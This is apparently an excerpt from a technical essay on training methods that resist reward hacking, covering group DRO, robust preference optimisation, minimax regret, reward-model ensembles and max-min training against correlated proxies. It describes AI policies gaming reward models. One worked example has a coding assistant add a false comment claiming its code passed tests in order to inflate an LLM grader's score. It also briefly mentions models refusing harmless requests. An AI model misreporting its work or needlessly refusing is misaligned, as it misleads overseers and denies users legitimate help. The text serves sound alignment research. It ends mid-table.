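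Worst-group training loss is itself a proxy for worst-group performance on new cases, because a network can bring it to zero by memorising a few rare examples, much as the lookup-table compiler passed its visible tests. The strong penalty reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the smallest group was still 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group.

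To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 but only 0.03 to that of a group of 5,000. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. But they chose $C$ and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, so the validation set became a scored set. For Waterbirds, they could build a validation set with many more rare images than the training data had, and they warn that tuning would be noisier without such a set.

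### The choice of groups and the cost to the average

In the tuned comparison, average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds, from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA and from 82.8% to 81.4% on MultiNLI. That loss is worth accepting if deployment may contain many more rare cases than training did, but not if the mix will stay the same.

A simpler method gives every group equal weight. Its worst-group accuracy came within 6 points of group DRO's on the image tasks, but on MultiNLI it was 64.8%, lower than with ordinary training. Equal weighting corrects only for group size, whereas group DRO adjusts the weights according to measured loss, so it can give more weight to a large group that is hard to learn.

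Someone still has to define the groups. Sagawa and colleagues tested an imperfect definition on CelebA by replacing the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and adding four irrelevant features, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups instead of four. Training with these groups gave 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the original four, compared with 86.7% when training with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. The result is encouraging, but lipstick is closely related to gender in these photographs. If nobody suspects a shortcut, the chosen groups may all contain the same mix of cases where it works and cases where it fails, so reweighting them would change very little.

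Groups can also be based on the model's own results. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts prompts into bins, for example by how difficult they are for the model at that point in training. This needs no prior knowledge of a shortcut, but a prompt can be difficult because its answer key is wrong. If the labels in one group are coin flips, the usual log loss there can't fall below $\ln 2\approx0.69$, however good the model is. Once every other group is below 0.69, the worst-case objective no longer rewards improving them.

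### Worst groups in preference training

Developers often train language models on pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does this without a separate reward model, by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, define

$$h_\pi=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

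which measures how much further the policy $\pi$ favours the preferred answer than the reference policy did. The DPO loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(\beta h_\pi)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ is a constant.

If most of the pairs come from one population, the average mostly reflects its preferences. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, therefore minimise the loss of the worst-off group:

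$$\min_\pi\ \max_g\ \mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal D_g)$$

where $\mathcal D_g$ holds the preference pairs from group $g$. The algorithm is close to group DRO, with an additional correction for group size. The prompt also names the group, so the model can give different groups different answers.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a version of their method with a squared loss on survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each country, they used the most popular option as the preferred answer and a random other option as the rejected one. Averaged over five runs, the robust version of Gemma-2B, a small language model, had a lower loss and higher accuracy in its worst group than the ordinary version. The algorithm put more weight on two groups that the model had handled poorly before preference training. They say the method has no significant advantage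 when groups are similar in size and difficulty. They also suggest blending the worst-case and average objectives when the worst-case version lowers average performance too much.

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, use no group labels at all. Their method, DRTO, builds on a form of reinforcement learning that rewards each token of an answer, rather than only the whole answer. The model writes a batch of answers, and each answer $i$ gets a training loss $L_i$, which is high if the answer earned less reward than expected. One version of DRTO weights the answers in proportion to $e^{\eta L_i}$, much as group DRO weights groups. The other, based on the chi-squared divergence, minimises

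$$\bar L+\sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma_L$$

where $\bar L$ is the average loss in the batch, $\sigma_L$ is its standard deviation, and $\rho$ limits how far the weights can move from equality. With $\rho=0.1$, the penalty is about a third of a standard deviation. A similar method for preference pairs is Dr. DPO, by Wu and co-authors (2024), which Jin and colleagues describe as reweighting the pairs to protect against noisy data.

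They trained Llama 3 8B on 10,000 mathematics problems and tested it on other sets of problems.

| Test | Same method without DRO | Better DRTO version |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 73.2% | 79.9% |
| GSM8K in German | 60.8% | 66.0% |
| GSM-Plus (problems with distracting changes) | 53.0% | 57.2% |
| MathQA (more varied problems) | 44.1% | 45.2% |

The paper's headline improvement of 9.17% on GSM8K is relative to the starting accuracy and amounts to 6.7 percentage points. The gain disappeared when the researchers trained on GSM8K's own training problems instead. The two DRTO versions scored 80.1% and 79.8%, compared with 80.2% for the method without DRO. The benefit also depended on the token-level reward. Adding the same reweighting to PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm without this reward, raised its GSM8K accuracy only from 73.2% to 73.8%.

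These results are evidence that DRO can make a model less sensitive to changes in wording and format, but they do not show whether it reduces reward hacking, because the reward stays the same throughout. An answer that exploits the reward scores highly and so has a low loss. The reweighting makes it count for less in the update, but training still favours it.

### Rare situations that separate two goals

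Even when the reward is right, an agent can learn the wrong goal. Suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that goes to the corner does almost as well as one that looks for the cheese, but it fails when the cheese is elsewhere. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal.

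Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how to prevent an agent from learning a substitute goal instead of the intended one. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels (here, mazes) in which the two goals call for different behaviour. If the total reward in each level is between 0 and 1, an agent that always follows the substitute goal loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it may stop at a policy that fails in all of the levels where the goals differ. With $\alpha=1\%$ and $\varepsilon=2\%$, for example, such a policy's average reward is already close enough to the optimum for training to stop.

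Their remedy is to train against the level with the highest regret. For a policy $\pi$ in level $z$, regret is

$$G(\pi;z)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';z)-V(\pi;z)$$

where $V$ is the expected reward, so regret is the amount lost compared with the best policy for that level. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest. An agent that can see the whole maze could, in principle, act optimally in all of them, so the smallest possible value is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that value has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, however rare the level was in training.

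Training uses regret instead of the lowest reward because some mazes may be impossible. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy earns zero in that maze. The lowest reward over all mazes is then zero whatever the mouse does, so it provides no reason to learn anything. Regret is also zero in an impossible maze, but a regret of zero means that the maze needs no attention. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for the lowest reward, the agents did not become competent in any kind of level. The coin-flip labels in group DRO cause a similar problem, because loss, like reward, doesn't account for the best achievable result.

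The main experiments used three maze games. Ordinary training drew levels at random. The regret-based methods kept a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trained on those. ACCEL, the more advanced method, also edited stored levels to make similar ones. The researchers varied $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents on levels that mostly separated the two goals.

In two of the games, agents given ordinary training learned the substitute goal unless about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third, about 1% was enough. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some with less. ACCEL succeeded in all three games even at 0.001%, or one level in 100,000, when it had the exact regret.

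Calculating the exact regret required a separate program that solved each maze, which is impossible for most real tasks. A practical alternative is to compare the agent's current reward with the best it has achieved in that level. This estimate was so inaccurate in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests that ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The important levels had few chests, and the mouse rarely opened many of them by luck, so the estimate of the available reward was too low. The regret-based methods also could not learn from separating levels when $\alpha$ was zero, unless the edits could create some.

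Both the theory and the experiments assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice this is often where a reward function is wrong.

### Neglected groups and a wrong grader

A coding assistant might receive 70% of its requests for Python, 20% for Java and 10% for Rust, with a language model grading its code from 0 to 100. Policy A is trained to maximize the average grade, and policy B to maximize the grade in its worst language. The grader scores both accurately. Policy C writes worse code, with true scores of 70, 65 and 50, but adds a comment claiming that the code has passed all its tests. The grader treats the comment as true and adds 25 points in every language.

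| Policy | Python | Java | Rust | Average grade | Lowest grade | True lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 45 | 83.5 | 45 | 45 |
| B | 82 | 78 | 65 | 79.5 | 65 | 65 |
| C | 95 | 90 | 75 | 92.0 | 75 | 50 |

The worst-case rule correctly prefers B to A. A does poorly on Rust because Rust hardly affects the average, and the lowest grade reveals this. Sagawa and colleagues' bird example is similar. The labels were right in every group, and the only problem was that the model did poorly on one of them.

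Once C is available, it wins under both rules. If $R_g$ is the true score in group $g$ and the grader adds the same error $b$ everywhere, then

$$\min_g\,(R_g+b)=\min_g R_g+b$$

and the lowest grade rises by the full amount of the error. The models that refused harmless requests in the automated-researcher experiment are a real example.

Reweighting could even help a trick spread. Suppose the assistant has learned to add the false comment in Python but not in Rust. Rust then has the lowest grades, so the algorithm gives it more weight, and the easiest way to raise those grades is to add the comment there too.

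A worst-case rule can catch a grading error if at least one group's grades don't contain the error. Suppose the developer grades Rust by running hidden tests, so the comment doesn't raise the grade there. C's grades become 95, 90 and 50. Its average of 89.5 still beats B's, but its lowest grade is now 50, so B wins under the worst-case rule. This works only if the groups differ in how the developer grades them as well as in what they contain. The same reasoning is behind taking the minimum over several reward models or training against a range of possible rewards.

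Accurate grading in one group still protects only that group. An assistant that recognises Rust requests could write honest Rust code that scores 66 and keep adding the false comment elsewhere. Its grades would be 95, 90 and 66, so it would beat B by one point under the worst-case rule. But its true scores in Python and Java would be 70 and 65, which are 12 and 13 points lower than B's.

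## Does taking the lowest score from several reward models prevent reward hacking?

Developers who train a language model against a learned reward model can train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. This reduces reward hacking when the reward models make different mistakes, but it doesn't prevent reward hacking entirely. Reward models with similar origins often overrate the same bad answers, and then even the lowest score is too high.

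### Over-optimisation of a single reward model

Training a language model against a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers usually improves its answers at first. After a while, the answers get worse even though the reward model's score for them keeps rising. Researchers call this form of reward hacking *over-optimisation*.

Measuring reward hacking with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

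They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. They measured how far each method had moved from the reference policy by the *KL divergence*, which is the average of $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the answers $y$ that the new policy gives. For best-of-n sampling, they calculated it as $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the gold score closely follows

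$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for instance, the peak is at $d=2.5$, or about 1,400 answers, and choosing from more than that makes the chosen answer worse. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

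Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold scores. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Random noise in the proxy doesn't easily explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise both followed bell curves, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. So either some errors are much larger than a bell curve would produce, or the errors are related to the content of the answers.

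### How preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $D$, the gain in gold reward is at most

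$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

and a suitable procedure can come within a constant factor of this. The $\sqrt D$ part matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues observed. The new part is the limit set by the data, which also tells developers how far to optimise. The divergence they allow should grow with $\ln(pM)$, since a smaller allowance wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

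Aouad and colleagues tested the data part with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached each time. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0% and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, this 500-fold increase in data raises it by only about 40%. The formula predicts the peak gold score but not how far the score falls afterwards.

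The upper limit applies however a developer uses the comparisons, so in this theoretical model, five reward models that learn from the same comparisons can't exceed it, although they may get closer to it than one does. The theory leaves out the knowledge that real reward models have from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text.

### The mean, the minimum and a penalty for disagreement

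A group of reward models that score the same answers is an *ensemble*. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine its scores. If $R_1(a),\dots,R_k(a)$ are the members' scores for an answer $a$, these are

$$\bar R(a)=\frac1k\sum_i R_i(a),\qquad \min_i R_i(a),\qquad \bar R(a)-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(R_i(a)-\bar R(a)\big)^2$$

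*Worst-case optimisation* uses the lowest score from the reward models. The last formula subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance of their scores, so an answer loses points when the models disagree about it.

Suppose three reward models score answers to a user's question from 0 to 10, and $\lambda=0.5$.

| Answer | True reward | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
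| Plain and correct | 6 | 6, 7, 6 | 6.3 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Drifts off topic | 5 | 10, 5, 5 | 6.7 | 5 | 3.9 |
| Long list that avoids the question | 3 | 9, 8, 9 | 8.7 | 8 | 8.6 |
| Excellent but unusual | 9 | 9, 9, 4 | 7.3 | 4 | 4.6 |

One model overrates the off-topic answer so badly that that answer beats the plain one on the mean. The other two rate it accurately, so the minimum and the variance penalty both put the plain answer ahead. All three models overrate the long list, and it beats the plain answer under every rule. The variance penalty barely affects it because the models give it similar scores.

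The last row shows that pessimism can lead to a worse choice. One model scores the excellent answer too low, so both cautious rules pick the plain one, while the mean picks the excellent one.

Taking the lowest score also requires the reward models to use the same scale. A reward model trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt learns only the difference between their scores, so adding 3 to all its scores for that prompt would fit the data equally well. If one model's scores were all 3 points higher than the others', that model would usually have no effect on the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

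### Gains with a synthetic gold model

Coste and colleagues used a set-up like Gao and colleagues', with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five much smaller reward models. They trained the five models on identical data, varying only the random seeds, which set the initial values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

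With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 answers, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to any over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. For a proxy of 44 million parameters, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and 70% to 75% higher when they were noisy. These scores were measured at the end of the search, after over-optimisation had hurt the single models, so a developer who stopped the search at a single model's peak would gain less by switching to an ensemble.

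In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered final performance considerably. With noisy labels, disagreement among the ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold during training on their mean score, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This fits the idea that the policy trained on the mean was exploiting individual members. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth member helped little.

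### Human preferences and different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human annotators' preferences for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant. For a third task, writing summaries that are consistent with a news article, they used models trained to judge whether one text follows from another. They pretrained five language models of each size with different random seeds, which changed the starting values and the sample of text each model saw. They fine-tuned each model five times on the reward data for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

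These 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but they gave different scores to the answers that optimisation selected. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored that summary 2.21 points above a typical one. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 when scored by models from other pretraining runs. Reward models that share pretraining therefore tend to share some mistakes, even if their fine-tuning differs.

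The researchers built ensembles of five reward models from either kind of variation. The table covers the largest reward models used in these ensembles. It gives the share of prompts on which an even larger reward model preferred the best-of-n answer to one from the original policy.

| Reward | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Helpful assistant, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
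| Different fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Different pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Using different pretraining seeds improved results with both the minimum and the mean. The minimum did worse than the mean in all four comparisons, although it was slightly ahead with the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, where individual scores were probably noisier. Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum worse overall and left it out of their tables of reinforcement-learning results.

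Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further and exposed more hacking. On the assistant task with the smallest reward models, the researchers halved the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025. The evaluator's score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single reward model and from 1.50 to 0.04 for the mean of an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds. It fell less, from 1.75 to 1.22, for the mean of an ensemble with different pretraining seeds.

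The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared their mistakes. The researchers found more reward hacking when they instead used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those data, as the evaluator.

### Mistakes that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for particular hacks that survived in ensembles with different pretraining seeds, using the mean as the example. They found five.

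- On the assistant task, about half of all answers became lists, compared with 8% of answers in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied much longer passages from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became very short.
- The same summaries also left out numbers.

Policies trained on individual reward models in the ensemble mostly changed in the same ways. In the Reddit data, people preferred slightly longer summaries, and all the reward models extended this preference to lengths far beyond any they had seen. An ensemble can estimate uncertainty well near its training data, but further away its members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Taking the minimum would have limited the hack if even one member had given these long summaries a low score, but none did.

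Using reward models from unrelated families doesn't necessarily prevent reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems, using the average judgement of four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families as the reward. Accuracy on GSM8K rose at first, then declined while the reward continued to increase. The experiment used the average, so it doesn't show whether the lowest score would have worked better.

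Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much averaging can achieve when errors are correlated. If $J$ judges' errors have the same variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, the mean of their scores is only as reliable as the mean of

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With $\rho=0.5$, five judges are worth 1.67 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two. Afrin and Shihab also bound how much the chosen answer's score can overstate its quality when a search picks the best of $N$ answers. Apart from any error that is the same for every answer to a prompt, the bound on the average overstatement is the same $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ that limits the luckiest candidate's lead on a test, with $\sigma$ now reflecting the size of the ensemble's error. Under the simplest assumptions, five judges with a correlation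 of 0.5 reduce this by 23% compared with a single judge. Five independent judges would reduce it by 55%.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result in favour of averaging. If a proxy's judgements are close to the true ones on the reference policy's answers, the gains from training on the proxy carry over to the true reward. The paper also derives how quickly an averaged ensemble converges. Errors that all members share limit how accurate the average can be.

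The reward models' scores alone aren't enough to measure an error that all the models share. Suppose every model gives long answers 2 extra points. The scores would be the same if long answers really were 2 points better and the models were right. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, and also show that disagreement between the models gives no information about a shared error. They measure disagreement with the same variance that Coste and colleagues subtract, so that penalty can't detect a shared error either. A developer needs some outside measurement of quality, such as a program that checks answers exactly.

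### Cheaper ensembles and merged models

Running five large reward models takes a lot of memory and time. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) instead used one language model with three small scoring layers and took the lowest of the three scores. In reinforcement learning, this did about as well on a gold model as three separate reward models, and clearly better than a single reward model. But the three separate models were all versions of the same pretrained network, so the comparison doesn't show that shared layers can replace the diversity from separate pretraining.

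Other methods combine the models' parameters instead of their scores. WARM (Ramé et al., 2024) averages the parameters of several reward models into one. UMM-RM (Fu and Xue, 2026) starts with a *mixture of experts*, a network in which some layers contain several alternative parts and a router chooses which to use. It makes eight copies of these layers, trains them on preference data with one copy always active, and then merges them into an ordinary reward model.

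With a base model of 1.1 billion parameters, the merged model scored answers as fast as a single reward model, while an ensemble of four took four times as long. The merged model took about twice as long to train as a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, its gold scores still declined after their peak but stayed well above those of a single reward model.

Fu and Xue also had GPT-4.1 nano compare answers from the trained policies. The best version of their method won 28% of comparisons against the minimum of an ordinary ensemble, lost 12% and tied the rest. Against the mean, it won 22% and lost 18%. The version with fewer active experts lost to the mean more often than it won, but easily beat the minimum. So here too the minimum was a weaker rule than the mean. However, the reward models were poor, and even the best version agreed with human preferences only 58% to 61% of the time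 on three test sets, where guessing would get 50%.

### When the minimum helps

Write each member's score as the true reward plus an error, $R_i(a)=R(a)+e_i(a)$. Then

$$\min_i R_i(a)=R(a)+\min_i e_i(a)$$

The lowest score avoids overrating an answer exactly when at least one of the reward models doesn't overrate it. To prevent reward hacking, this has to hold for every answer that optimisation might exploit, although it can be a different model each time. If all the models overrate an answer, the lowest score overrates it only by the smallest of their errors.

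When the condition holds for the answer $\hat a$ with the highest minimum score, its true reward is at least as high as the lowest score of any answer $a_0$ that it replaces:

$$R(\hat a)\ \ge\ \min_i R_i(\hat a)\ \ge\ \min_i R_i(a_0)$$

In the earlier example, the plain answer's lowest score is 6, so any replacement that meets the condition must be worth at least 6. The long list fails the condition and is worth only 3. The guarantee is weak if one of the reward models badly underrates the original answer, because the replacement then only has to beat a very low score.

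Taking the lowest score works when at least one reward model doesn't overrate a bad answer. If the models' errors are independent, this is likely for any one answer, but a long search can still find exceptions. For example, if each of five models independently has a 20% chance of overrating a bad answer, all five will overrate about 1 in 3,125. Among 12,500 bad answers, about four would therefore get high scores from every model. If the models also share a preference for long lists, the policy can raise all five scores just by learning to write long lists.

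Varying the reward models' pretraining makes their errors differ more than varying only the fine-tuning seed, which has little effect. Training each model on different preference data might also help, but each would have less data, and Coste and colleagues trained every model on all the data because smaller amounts produced worse reward models. None of these changes affects what the models are meant to measure. For example, a short summary with no numbers makes fewer claims that could contradict the article, so factual-consistency models may all rate it highly, however many there are and however accurate. Adding a model that checks whether the summary includes the article's main figures would lower the minimum score for summaries that omit them.

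## Can a policy be trained against the worst reward its proxy allows?

Developers can train a policy against the worst true reward compatible with its proxy if they assume how strongly the two correlate in ordinary behaviour. The worst case then covers every reward function with that correlation, whereas taking the lowest score from five reward models fails when all five share a mistake. But if the assumed correlation is wrong, a disastrous policy can look safe.

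### Penalising behaviour that is rare under the reference policy

The correlation $r$ that Laidlaw and colleagues require of a proxy says little about situations that the reference policy hardly ever encounters, such as a car stopped for good on an on-ramp. They therefore penalise a policy for moving into such situations, and measure the move by the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

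$$\chi^2=\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}[L-1],\qquad\text{where}\quad L=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

If a policy spends 100 times as much of its time in some situation as the reference policy, the term in brackets is 99. The KL divergence, the usual penalty for language models, uses the logarithm of the ratio, which is only 4.6. The chi-squared penalty is therefore much larger for behaviour that used to be rare.

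Let $P$ be the proxy after standardising it, so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let $Z$ be the true reward standardised in the same way. The difference $P-rZ$ is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, and its variance under the reference policy is $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference policy to $\pi$ can change its average by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Rearranging this gives a lower bound on the true improvement:

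$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}[P]-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

*Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation* (ORPO) maximises the expression in brackets. In the proxy's original units, this means maximising $J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so a weaker correlation means a larger penalty. Any policy that raises the bound above zero earns more true reward than the reference policy, but such a policy may not exist.

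Penalising occupancy, and not just the choice of actions, matters because small changes in action can add up. In the insulin simulation, a policy can give only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step, yet over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a true improvement. The distinction disappears for a chatbot trained on single replies, because its actions don't lead to new situations.

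The table gives the median true reward over five training runs in each of their five environments.

| Environment | Reference policy | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
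| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |

ORPO beat the reference policy in every test. It achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the reference policy in the traffic and insulin simulations, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy leaves out the political damage from lockdowns. Keeping a policy close to the reference policy can prevent it from exploiting that omission, but doesn't give it the missing information about political damage. For the language model, the difference in results between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between runs.

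These results slightly overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A developer who could measure the true reward well enough to choose the strength this way would have less need of a proxy. However, the occupancy penalties did well over a wider range of strengths than the action penalties.

### Deriving the worst reward

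ORPO's bound is valid, but for many policies no reward function with correlation $r$ is as bad as the bound allows. Liu, Sun and Zheng remove this slack in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They train the policy to do as well as possible against an imagined adversary, who sees the policy and picks the worst reward function with correlation $r$. This is a *max-min* problem, since the policy maximises the reward that the adversary minimises.

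The uncertainty set contains every reward function with correlation $r$ and a fixed mean $M$ and standard deviation $V$ under the reference policy. Changing $M$ or $V$ shifts or rescales every policy's worst case in the same way and doesn't change which policy is best, so we can set $M=0$ and $V=1$. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi\ \min_R\ \mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[R]=0,\quad \mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[R^2]=1,\quad \mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[RP]=r$$

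where $\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}$ is an average over the reference policy's occupancy measure.

The objective is an average over the new policy's behaviour, whereas the constraints are averages over the reference policy's. The ratio $L$ puts them on the same footing, because weighting by it turns one average into the other:

$$\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}[R]=\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[L\,R]$$

This step is called a *change of measure*.

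Next, split the reward into the part that the constraints fix and the part that the adversary controls. Any reward in the set has the form

$$R=rP+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,U$$

where $U$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary can choose only $U$. The ratio splits in a similar way, as $L=1+mP+D$. Here $m=\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}[P]$ is the policy's standardised proxy score, and $D$ is the change in behaviour that is left after accounting for a shift in proportion to the proxy. Since $U$ is uncorrelated with both the constant and $P$, only $D$ matters to the adversary:

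$$\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}[R]=rm+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[D\,U]$$

The average of $D^2$ is $\chi^2-m^2$. The adversary therefore does the most damage by pointing $U$ in exactly the opposite direction to $D$, which gives the worst reward

$$R^*=rP-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{L-1-mP}{\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}}$$

This reward marks down whatever the policy does more often than a shift in proportion to the proxy would explain. Substituting it into the objective leaves an ordinary maximisation:

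$$\max_\pi\ \ r\,\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}[P]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}[P]^2}$$

Liu and colleagues derive this formula using Lagrange multipliers. Because the uncertainty set isn't convex, they use a geometric argument like the one above to show that the solution is a global minimum for the adversary.

If the true reward is in the set, the policy improves on the reference policy by at least the value of this expression, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. A positive value rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. The guarantee also assumes that the policy enters only situations that the reference policy sometimes visits, and that the developer knows the ratio $L$ exactly.

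For the same policy and the same $r$, this guarantee is never lower than ORPO's. With both training objectives in units of the standardised proxy score, ORPO multiplies its penalty by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ and the max-min method multiplies its own by $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$. These weights are 0.6 and 0.75 at $r=0.8$, but 0.95 and 3.2 at $r=0.3$. However, the max-min penalty subtracts $m^2$, so it doesn't penalise changes in behaviour that simply follow the proxy.

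### An example with three states

Suppose a reference policy spends 49.5% of its time in one state, 49.5% in a second and 1% in a third. The proxy reward is 0, 1 and 3 in these states, and its assumed correlation with the true reward is 0.8. With only three states, the constraints on the mean, standard deviation and correlation leave exactly two possible true rewards, A and B.

| | First state | Second state | Third state |
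|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the reference policy's time | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| Proxy | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Standardised proxy | −0.94 | 0.85 | 4.45 |
| True reward A | −0.97 | 1.01 | −1.78 |
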